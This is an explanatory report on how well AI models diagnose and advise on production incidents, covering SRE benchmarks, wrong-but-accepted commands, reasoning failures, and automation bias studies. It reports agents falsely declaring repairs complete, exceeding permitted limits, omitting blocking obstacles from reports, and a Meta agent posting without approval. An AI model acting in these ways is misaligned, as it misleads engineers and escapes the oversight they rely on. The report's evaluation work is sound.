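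Incident-Arena, from October 2026, has the newest results and the strictest definition of a successful repair. It uses three large applications, including a copy of a workplace chat service with 47 running parts. After the model signals that it has finished, traffic continues for three minutes, and error rates and response times must stay within normal limits. The test then restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. The model also fails if it damages data or changes anything outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64.3% of runs at its highest-scoring setting. Averaged over all settings for how long a model reasons, it passed 59%, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 44% for Claude Fable 5.1. There are only 20 tasks, so small differences between models may not mean much.

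Real incidents can also overlap, which these tests mostly leave out. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about 60 faults within an hour, so about six are active at any time, and calls the agent every two minutes. For each fault, the agent gets a third of a point for grouping the right alerts, another third if it then finds the cause, and the last third if it also repairs the fault. An agent that found every cause but repaired nothing would score 67 out of 100. The best of ten methods scored 41.3, and agents almost never completed a repair. However, the benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, so a slow but correct repair earns nothing.

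| Benchmark | What the model does | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* | Lists the components at fault in a recorded incident | It lists every root cause, and loses marks for wrong suspects | 56.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Diagnoses a recorded incident | It identifies the right component and type of fault | 86% on one application, GLM-5.1 with Codex; 68% on the other, GPT-5 |
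| SREGym | Diagnoses and repairs a live system | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% repaired, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| SRE-Marathon | Runs a live system with overlapping faults | It groups the alerts, finds the cause and makes the repair | 41.3 out of 100 |
| Incident-Arena | Repairs a live system | Service recovers under traffic, the repair lasts and nothing else suffers | 64.3%, GPT-6 Astra |

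The percentages are not comparable with one another because the tasks and the definitions of success differ. ITBench-AA, a diagnosis-only version of ITBench, penalizes long lists of suspects especially heavily. A model that misses any root cause scores 0, and otherwise its score is the share of its suspects that are real causes (Artificial Analysis and IBM, *ITBench-AA*, 2026). At the benchmark's launch in May 2026, every model scored below 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 and scored 46%. Models that investigated for longer tended to add components that were only showing symptoms, and an on-call engineer would have had to check each of those as well.

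### Repair by the model and advice to a person

None of the five benchmarks measures advice that a person reads and acts on. Two evaluate only the diagnosis. In the other three, the model repairs the system itself, so its success rate can overestimate or underestimate the quality of its advice.

Retrying can raise an agent's mitigation success rate. In SREGym, agents successfully mitigated 22% to 62% of the cases they had misdiagnosed, depending on the agent. Sometimes the agent applied a standard remedy that happened to work, and sometimes it saw that the fault was still there and tried something else. One agent made an average of 3.8 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.9 when it was right. If the same model were advising an engineer, the engineer would carry out the failed attempts on a service that customers are using, and might well stop listening after the second.

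The success rate can also be lower, because a model can identify the remedy and still fail the test. In Incident-Arena, agents took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 runs but passed only 966 of them. In about half of the other 672, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing or duplicated records remained. In nearly all the rest, it broke a safety rule, often after making the right change. In 38 runs, it corrected the size of a connection pool and then raised it past the permitted limit.

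An engineer who received the same actions as written advice could have waited for the backlog to clear and left the pool alone. Unless the advice included the expected effect and a way to confirm it, the engineer might also have stopped too early. Partial advice is a more serious problem. The agent made only some of the necessary changes in 595 runs on tasks with several faults, and it declared the repair complete in 549 of them.

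In a direct test of advice, the model would write its recommendation once, and a person or program would then carry it out exactly as written in the simulated system. The advice would fail if an action couldn't be run because a value was missing, or if an exact command targeted the wrong service and the system didn't recover. Takayama's trial of Amazon's mitigation plans came close to this, but it involved only two faults, and the agent made the changes itself after approval.

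### What repair time can show

Users care how long an outage lasts, so companies often judge advice by whether incidents end sooner. Time to mitigation measures whether the whole response worked, which the text of the advice cannot show. Correct advice that takes ten minutes to understand rightly does badly on this measure.

A short repair time does not show that the advice was right. In SREGym, Codex with GPT-5.4 had the shortest average time to mitigation, 376 seconds, yet repaired only 63.7% of faults. The agent with the best repair rate, 78.5%, took 771 seconds. To keep failures from lowering the average, Clark and colleagues counted every run that ran out of time as 1,800 seconds, but a run in which the agent quickly submits a failed repair still counts as a short one. If all of Codex's failures had counted as 1,800 seconds, they alone would have brought its average to more than 650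 seconds.

Leaving failures out is also misleading. SRE-Marathon reports the median repair time over only the faults the agent repaired. An agent that repairs only two easy faults, in three minutes each, therefore gets a better median than one that repairs those two just as fast and also repairs ten hard faults in eight minutes each. A company makes the same mistake if it reports how quickly its engineers resolve incidents "with AI help" but leaves out incidents in which the advice did not lead to a fix and another team took over.

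Repair time also includes many delays that advice cannot affect. Measurement may start before anyone notices the fault, and it continues while the engineer waits for approval, servers restart and queues empty. Agents in Incident-Arena took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, but in many of those runs the service was still outside its limits long after that. For auth-service, even a perfect recommendation in the first minute would not make the rollback faster.

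Microsoft's figures for troubleshooting guides and Amazon's for its runbook assistant have another weakness, because the incidents with advice may differ in other ways from those without it. To attribute a difference in results to the advice, a company has to decide at random which incidents get it and then count all of them, including those that nobody resolved quickly. For that reason, Google's controlled comparison of engineers with and without suggested causes is better evidence.

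Even a careful experiment of this kind gives only an average over many incidents, so it cannot show whether a particular recommendation was good. If logins recover six minutes after the page, the engineer may have followed the model's advice to roll auth-service back to 2.3.0, or may have started the rollback before the advice appeared.

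## Precise advice that is wrong

A recommendation can contain every detail the engineer needs and still be wrong. The harm depends largely on whether the system accepts the recommended command. A rejected command produces an immediate error message, so the engineer loses only seconds. But if the system accepts the command, the engineer has changed a live service for a bad reason and may not realize it for several minutes.

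The table gives six variants of the advice on auth-service. Suppose the service runs on eight servers and Europe has a separate copy in an environment called `prod-eu`, where logins work.

| Error | Variant | What the system does | What the engineer notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound command, wrong diagnosis | Return auth-service to 2.3.0 when the real fault is a slow database | Carries it out | Every server reports 2.3.0, but logins keep failing |
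| Right action, wrong target | The same rollback in `prod-eu` | Carries it out | The command succeeds and the graph of failed logins does not move |
| Invented option | `kubectl rollout undo` with `--to-version=2.3.0` | Rejects it | A message about an unknown flag |
| Invented version | Return to 2.3.1, which the team never released | Accepts it, then cannot find the program | New servers do not start |
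| Step that was once correct | Return to 2.1.4, as the team did last spring | Carries it out if 2.1.4 is still in storage | Logins may recover, but months of other changes disappear |
| Correct fix, dangerous moment | Return to 2.3.0 while the servers are close to capacity | Carries it out | Failures rise above 45% before they fall |

Only the invented option is certain to fail harmlessly.

### What the system rejects and what it lets through

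Kubernetes checks that a command is well formed and that the deployment it names exists, but it cannot check whether the command is a good idea. The `--to-revision` option of `kubectl rollout undo` selects an older configuration by Kubernetes' own running count, not by the team's version number. If someone instead uses `--to-version`, a plausible option that does not exist, `kubectl` reports an error and changes nothing. A guessed revision number would be more dangerous, because a small whole number may well match an old configuration, which Kubernetes would then restore.

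Unlike an invented option, an invented version gets past `kubectl`, which does not check whether the program is in the registry. When the engineer asks for 2.3.1, `kubectl` reports that it has updated the deployment. Kubernetes then replaces the servers in batches, and by default it may take up to a quarter of them out of service before their replacements are ready. Two of the eight servers stop, their replacements cannot start because 2.3.1 does not exist, and the other six keep running 2.4.0 with more traffic each. Some teams configure Kubernetes to stop all the old servers first, in which case the invented version would take logins down completely.

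An invented setting can be harder to notice than either. Suppose the model recommends raising the limit on database connections with this command:

`kubectl -n prod set env deployment/auth-service DB_POOL_MAX=200`

Kubernetes allows a setting of any name, so it accepts the command and restarts the servers to apply the new setting. Auth-service ignores that setting if it reads its limit from one with a different name. But the restart also closes every open connection, so if 2.4.0 leaks connections, logins may improve for a few minutes and the engineer will wrongly credit the new setting.

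A step that was once correct may also fail harmlessly if the tool it uses no longer exists. It causes trouble when part of the old setup still works. Many teams now keep the intended configuration in a central repository and run a tool that reverts any server that differs from it. If an engineer followed an old runbook and rolled back manually, the rollback would succeed and logins would recover, but some minutes later the tool would restore 2.4.0. An engineer who had closed the incident by then would be paged again and might look for a second fault.

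If the advice names the wrong target, the usual check afterwards can also mislead. A model that wrote `prod-eu` in the rollback command will probably write `prod-eu` in the version check too, and every server there will report 2.3.0. The graph of failed logins in `prod` is the only part of the advice that would reveal the mistake. Even after seeing it, an engineer who is sure the rollback worked may conclude that 2.4.0 did not cause the failed logins.

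Whether a correct fix is dangerous can come down to arithmetic. If the servers run at a share *u* of their capacity and the rollback takes a share *f* of them out of service at a time, the rest have to run at

*u* / (1 − *f*)

If the servers are at 80% of capacity and a restart takes out a quarter of them, the load on the rest rises to 0.80 / 0.75, or about 107% of their capacity, so more logins fail until the replacements are ready. At 3 a.m., with the servers at 40%, the same restart raises the load to only about 53%, and nobody notices. An engineer who sees failures rise right after running the correct command may think it was wrong and undo it, which restarts the servers again and brings the fault back.

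Access to live data reduces some of these errors much more than others. A model that has just queried Kubernetes will spell the deployment's name correctly, but it may still choose a deployment that isn't at fault. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but the system would have rejected most of the commands that live data corrects. A larger share of the remaining wrong commands will therefore run.

### How a wrong diagnosis arises

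An engineer can check a single false fact, such as a wrong version number, but a diagnosis can be wrong even when every fact in it is true. For example, Palcuie describes an outage at Anthropic that Claude has repeatedly misdiagnosed.

When the servers lose their cache of intermediate results, they suddenly have to reprocess many prompts without the spare capacity to do so. Requests and errors rise and later fall together on the monitoring graph, and Claude mistakes this for growing demand.

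Requests did increase around the time the errors began, but the lost cache caused both, so adding servers would cost money and leave the cache broken. Growing demand would produce much the same graph, but the number of requests arriving from customers would probably show which explanation is right. If that number has stayed flat, demand has not grown.

Palcuie can add the explanation to a file of standing instructions so that Claude understands this outage, but expects it to keep confusing correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations". This is why Palcuie does not trust language models with incident response. Palcuie concedes that people have the same weakness and are quick to blame the latest release. Experienced engineers have an advantage only because they have seen the outage before.

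The same model is very good at collecting evidence. When programs were crashing in production, a colleague of Palcuie's who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training had Claude read the logs. Claude found the file, the line and the error message before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the logs himself. An engineer who checks a few of the figures in such an answer will find them correct and may then trust the conclusion too.

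This is one engineer's experience with one company's systems, and the talk gives no count of how often Claude's diagnoses are right. Newer models have come out since. But Palcuie works for the company that makes Claude and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

Coincidence in time is still a useful clue. Claude used it to correctly identify the feature flag that caused Anthropic's 44 missing tests, though this was proved only when a colleague switched the flag off.

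### Anchoring and arbitrary evidence

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic study of wrong diagnoses. The researchers wanted to know whether models fail because they reason badly or because of other factors, such as unwieldy data or a complicated arrangement of agents. So they made the task simpler than a real incident. They took 300 fault cases from two test applications, reduced the telemetry to short alerts, and supplied a map of which components call one another and which machines they run on.

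Six openly available models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, then had to rank the three most likely causes. For each cause, they had to name a component, a type of fault and the path along which the problem had spread. In one setup, the model received all the information at once and answered in a single pass. In the other two, it explored the map with simple tools, either step by step or after writing a plan. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

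At best, the models ranked the right component and fault first only 31% of the time on the smaller application and 3.5% on the larger one. Random guessing would have scored 2% and 0.1%. Letting the models explore rarely helped them find the cause.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 records of the models' reasoning. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of these, with an agreement score of 0.92 out of 1. Four of the failures went with wrong answers most clearly:

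| Failure | What it means | How it might look for auth-service |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The model settles on one explanation early and does not explore others | It sees the 14:23 deployment and never queries the database |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | It picks out some alerts for no good reason, when it should have started with, for example, the earliest or most frequent ones | It examines one server's errors when another server had the same errors first |
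| Failure to update | It keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts | It finds few idle connections but still reports a leak |
| Repetition | It goes over the same plan again and makes no progress | It announces three times that it will check the logs |

The judge marked a model as anchoring if it considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or planned to check several and did not follow through. For example, one model planned to look up the machines under three services but stopped after one.

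Answers with any one of these four failures were correct less often than answers without it, by at least 15 percentage points and at least 45% in relative terms. For example, if 40% of the diagnoses without anchoring were correct, at most 22% of those with anchoring would be. This measure is generous because it counts an answer as correct if any of its three suggested causes was right.

The figures do not prove that anchoring causes wrong diagnoses, because a difficult fault could lead a model both to fix on one idea and to get the answer wrong. GPT-5, the judge, may also have searched wrong answers more thoroughly for flaws if it could see which ones were wrong. Its instructions refer to the true cause as context and warn against marking a failure merely because the model's answer differed from it.

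Two failures appeared to go with *more* correct answers: relying on weak evidence, and blaming the component that reported a problem instead of the one that caused it. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to name three causes. A model with one good explanation had to find two more, which were often poor. An engineer who asks a model for three hypotheses about auth-service can therefore expect some of them to be weak.

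More data could also make the diagnosis worse. When the researchers withheld the alerts derived from traces, the share of correct answers rose by up to seven percentage points. With those alerts, the models had focused on which service called which and overlooked other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine. If another program were using up the memory on auth-service's machines, a model following calls from auth-service to its database could easily miss it.

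All six models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current products. The list of failures will probably stay relevant longer than the figures, since Palcuie saw a much stronger model stop investigating at the first explanation that fitted a graph.

Some of the failures are easy to check for, such as blaming a problem on something that happened after it began. For example, a model might blame a backup that began at 12:20 for trouble that began at 12:15. If the database behind auth-service had slowed down at 14:19, the deployment at 14:23 could not have caused the slowdown, even if the rest of the explanation fit. Someone can also mislead a model by planting false text in the logs.

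### Why confident wording is weak evidence

The abstract of Palcuie's talk compares the model, at times, to an overconfident junior. An engineer learns over months which colleagues say "definitely" only when they have checked. A model's "definitely" is useful only to the extent that the model uses the word less often when its answer is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose that 70% of a model's diagnoses are right, and that it words 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones confidently. Confident wording then multiplies the odds that a diagnosis is right, initially 70 to 30, by 95/85, which raises the probability from 70% to just over 72%. If the model worded only 20% of its wrong diagnoses confidently, confident wording would raise the probability to about 92%. An engineer in the middle of an incident will seldom know the real percentages.

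Related figures for general knowledge come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it has either declined or given a wrong answer. The firm calls the share of wrong answers among these failures the hallucination rate, which is effectively a rate of guessing. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how long the model reasons.

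| Model | Guessing rate | Share of its answers that would be wrong if it knew 60% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 3% |

The last column is an illustration, since the models do not all know 60% of the answers. It shows what the rate means for a reader, who sees only the answers a model gives. If the model knows a share *a* of the answers and guesses at a rate *g* on the rest, the share of its answers that are wrong is

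*g*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *g*(1 − *a*))

For GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, this is 0.236 / 0.836, or 28%.

Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed instead of declining on more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1%. It presumably declines most questions, so it would rarely mislead an engineer but would also rarely be of help.

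These rates do not apply directly to incidents, because the questions are about general facts and a model with access to the deployment history does not need to guess a version number. The rates matter when that access fails. One model might then reply that it could not find the previous version, while another might write "2.3.0" because that number usually comes before 2.4.0. The models that Tran and colleagues tested almost never declined to predict a mitigation, although they had very little information.

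Newer models are not always better at reporting such gaps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

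The same omission would be serious in a production incident, although the tests did not involve one. Suppose a model's query for auth-service's deployment history returns a permission error, and the model recommends version 2.3.0 anyway. The engineer reads the same sentence that a model with access would have written, so the wording doesn't show that the version number came from a pattern rather than a deployment record.

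### Amazon and Meta, March 2026

In March 2026, two large companies each confirmed that an employee had acted on inaccurate advice from an AI tool. Neither public account establishes that the advice came during a live incident. As far as outsiders can tell, it came before each incident and contributed to it.

In a statement disputing press reports about outages of its shopping website, Amazon said that one of several recent incidents involved AI tools. An engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. The company also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that it has since updated its internal guidance.

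*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes other details from internal documents that journalists obtained. The *Financial Times* reported four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. It also reported that a document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor until someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. CNBC reported a senior manager's plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. No public account connects the wiki's advice to the six-hour failure.

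Amazon's two statements are compatible only if "the cause" means the missing safeguard that let a mistake spread. Adding that safeguard first is reasonable, since a person could have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake. But Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition that an operator could have acted on. By that definition, there is a good case that the outdated page was a root cause, and the advice was a link between it and the outage. Amazon also sells AI tools to engineers, so it has an interest in not counting the advice as the cause.

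The advice sounds like a step that was once correct, but this is uncertain because the tool "inferred" it from the wiki, and the page may never have contained it. Amazon has not published the page, the advice or the command.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, a software engineer had an in-house AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that the answer was meant only for the engineer. An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours Meta staff could access company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

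Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. Clayton also said that the agent had only replied, and that the person who used the advice knew from a footer that it came from a bot. In Clayton's view, the engineer would have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* presents nearly the whole account as alleged, including the link between the advice and the exposure.

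A person made the harmful change, unlike in the outages that agents have caused by acting alone. The agent did post its answer without approval, and several headlines called it rogue. But the same wrong answer could have led to the same exposure if it had been shown privately to the engineer who asked for it.

Meta has not said what the advice was, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it was based on a wrong diagnosis, a wrong target or something the model made up. The system accepted whatever change the employee made. The service also kept working for Meta's users, because giving too many people access to data doesn't make requests fail. An engineer who checked the change by watching the error rate would have seen nothing wrong.

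## How people respond to precise advice

An engineer who reads a recommendation before running it can reject it, and the employees at Amazon and Meta who acted on wrong advice could have done so. How much protection this gives depends on how people treat advice from a machine. Telling people exactly what to do may make wrong advice more harmful, because a reader with a command ready to paste has less reason to think about the cause. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, hospital staff and security analysts, since researchers have run very few experiments with on-call engineers.

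### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it. An engineer makes an error of commission by rolling back auth-service on a model's advice while a graph on the same screen shows that the database is slow. If the model's summary covers only auth-service and the engineer therefore misses that payments have begun to fail too, the engineer has made an error of omission.

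Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an early experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They put 80 student volunteers, none of them pilots, in a basic flight simulator and gave half of the students an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it responded correctly far less often than those who had only the flight instruments, even though both groups could have read the instruments.

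### Status and command displays in the cockpit

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested whether instructions make a faulty aid more dangerous. They gave nine pilots a status display, which shows the condition of the aircraft, and nine a command display, which shows what the pilot should do about it. Another nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated landing approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

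Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they performed worse than the pilots with no aid, particularly if they used the command display or faced unfamiliar conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields such as medicine and process control.

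This experiment resembles an incident more than the others do, because the pilots had little time, a failing system and an action to choose. With nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The recommendation also goes further than the result supports, since an aid that gives commands could still do much more good than harm if it were wrong only once in a thousand flights. The finding about unfamiliar conditions is a problem for on-call work, because an engineer who has never touched auth-service has the most use for an exact command and is probably also the least able to spot a wrong one.

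### Flags and recommendations in emergency calls

In a larger experiment, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues changed only the wording of the advice (*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 2022). They had 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the participant had to either send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

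Some participants decided without AI. The others received advice from GPT-2, a language model that the researchers had trained in two versions. The biased version was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, and the unbiased version was not. The advice was either prescriptive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

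The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 40% chance of calling the police means odds of 40/60, or 0.67. The odds ratio here divides the odds of calling the police when the model suggested it by the odds when it did not. A ratio of 1 means the suggestion made no difference. If the chance is 40% without the suggestion, a ratio of 2.82 raises the odds to 1.88 and the chance to 65%, while a ratio of 0.87 lowers the chance to 37%.

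| Odds ratio for calling the police on the model's suggestion | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |

Clinicians followed the biased model's recommendations about as readily as the unbiased model's, despite their professional experience. When the biased model only flagged a risk, they did not measurably follow it (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.33). The biased recommendations also made their decisions discriminatory, with odds of calling the police 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men. There was no clear difference with biased flags or no AI.

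Descriptive wording also weakened good advice. Clinicians gave less weight to the unbiased model when it only flagged a risk. Non-experts hardly responded to flags, so the flags did no harm in their case. Clinicians seemed to distinguish between the two models' flags, but the confidence intervals overlap. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

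The direction of this effect probably carries over to incidents, since an engineer may also defer to "roll back auth-service" more readily than to "version 2.4.0 may be leaking connections". The size of the effect is a poor guide to how large it would be in incidents. Participants had two options, both known in advance, and the instructions already linked violence to the police, so a flag left them almost nothing to work out. An engineer who learns that 2.4.0 leaks connections still has to choose an action and find the command. The engineer can also check the claim against telemetry, while the participants had only a short summary of each call. The experiment also measured only whether decisions were biased, not whether they were correct.

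### Descriptions that mislead

Information that contains no instruction can also do serious harm. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient. Depending on the condition, they saw an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations marking the relevant parts of the patient's data, both or neither. Good performance meant high concern for the patients who were emergencies and low concern for the others.

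Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A loss can exceed 100% because the score measures how well participants told emergencies apart from other patients. For example, if participants without AI rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 3 for other patients, the gap is 4. A 100% loss closes that gap, and a 120% loss means they are slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

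If every prediction were at one of these extremes, the AI would have to be right between about 59% and 69% of the time for participants to break even. Such an average would hide that the algorithm did badly on some cases nurses found easy on their own, and that its predictions led nurses to get those cases wrong.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an AI that never told anyone what to do. It reports that the AI's prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed the annotations even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. A report that gives "bad deployment, 94% likely" in large type could affect an engineer in much the same way, whether or not it also gives a command. Printing the evidence beside a conclusion may therefore protect the reader less than one would hope.

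Security analysts do work closer to that of on-call engineers. Bono (2025) tested 167 of them in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group had no AI, and another saw an AI agent's verdict on each email with a brief reason. The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each analyst's queue by labelling one harmless email malicious and one malicious email harmless.

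| Agent's wrong verdict | Analysts who got it wrong with the agent | Analysts who got it wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

The difference in the top row could easily be chance. Analysts spent more time on malicious emails when they had the agent, which suggests that an alarm prompted them to look for themselves. A false all-clear discouraged them from looking. This suggests that wrongly telling an engineer "the database is healthy" may be more dangerous than wrongly telling them "roll back auth-service", because engineers are less likely to investigate a system that has just been cleared.

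Relying on the agent was still worthwhile on average. Analysts who saw its verdicts correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails it had labelled harmless, compared with 65% for analysts without it. In a queue with 19 such emails, that is about four more correct decisions, against 0.29 more missed attacks. The trial's scoring gives four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so the net gain was 2.8 points. Relying on the agent would have been a net loss only if a missed attack were more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The analysts' trust was also informed, because they knew that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

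A description can also turn into an order before it reaches the person who acts. Scientific American reports on an emergency room where an AI system flagged a patient for possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse followed protocol and told a nurse named Hart to start intravenous fluids at once. Hart saw the patient's dialysis catheter and refused, warning that the patient's failing kidneys could not cope with so much fluid. A software company would create the same problem if it required engineers to roll back any release that a model identifies as the cause of an incident.

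### Language-model errors and time pressure

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to doctors. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases, or about 12 minutes each. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

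Doctors who received AI advice with no planted errors scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73%, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since the other three cases had no planted errors, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which used ChatGPT-5.1, accuracy ratings shown beside the advice raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

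All the doctors in Pakistan had the same time limit, so their results do not separate the effect of hurry from that of the errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) separates the two effects for pathologists and other medical experts, using an AI that estimates the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. The experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments with AI, the AI's advice led them to move their estimate across an important threshold 67 times. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

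The AI's advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments, both with and without time pressure. When this happened under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. The numbers are too small for firm conclusions, but they suggest that a hurried engineer may not accept bad advice more often, but may make a larger error after accepting it.

### What on-call engineers think of recommended fixes

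Senja and colleagues interviewed six engineers at the company where they developed ARGUS, their assistant for Kubernetes incidents. One engineer had joined three months earlier, another had about 18 years of experience, and the group's workloads ranged from no incidents to about 30 a month. The researchers showed the engineers reports that ARGUS had written about deliberately caused faults. Each report gave a root cause, the evidence for it and a numbered list of recommended fixes.

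All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, and all six questioned the fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it", explaining that the tool would then only report what was happening. Deleting the fixes would not make the diagnosis more accurate, so the engineer probably meant that a wrong diagnosis is less dangerous if a person still has to choose the action. The pilot experiment supports that view, but the nurse experiment suggests that people should not fully trust a report just because it contains no instructions.

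The researchers conclude that ARGUS is reliable about what went wrong and less reliable about what to do next. Their ratings support this only weakly, since eight of the ten diagnoses got full marks for correctness and seven fixes were rated fully actionable. The stronger evidence is that both of the lowest marks were for fixes.

Four of the engineers mentioned failures by ARGUS, all of which involved systems it could not access. In one real incident, it correctly reported that Kubernetes could not download a program. A clean-up rule in Amazon's registry had deleted the program, but ARGUS had no access to AWS, and its report did not indicate that part of the explanation was missing. In the tests, seven of the 82 queries failed, all because of missing permissions or credentials.

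Wider access would probably improve the fixes, because an engineer who restores the deleted program without changing the clean-up rule may lose it again. But it would not prevent every mistake. In one test, ARGUS recommended searching the wrong registry even though both of its queries had succeeded and it had already retrieved the deployment's specification, which names the program's image.

ARGUS also gives each report a confidence label, calculated from the share of its queries that succeeded and the number of other kinds of source it found, such as runbooks and similar past incidents. The label is "Very High" if every query succeeded and ARGUS found at least two other kinds. The researchers first used the model's own confidence ratings, but these were inconsistent for the same fault.

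Two engineers found ARGUS's confidence label useful. Three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful, and one of them warned that showing high confidence too early could send the whole team in the wrong direction. The label measures how much evidence ARGUS collected, but these engineers wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right.

The label could mislead engineers about which fixes to check. Under the paper's rules, its published figures would put seven of the ten test reports at "Very High" and three at "High". All three reports with flawed fixes, including the one with the wrong registry, are among the seven. The three "High" reports had correct diagnoses and fixes that an engineer could carry out. An engineer who checked only the fixes labeled "High" would therefore have missed every flawed one. With only ten reports, though, all three flawed ones would fall among the seven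 by chance 29% of the time.

The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system and two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes faults. One engineer could use its report to decide, without opening a laptop, whether a night-time alert needed attention. All the engineers worked at the company that developed ARGUS, which may have made them judge it more generously.

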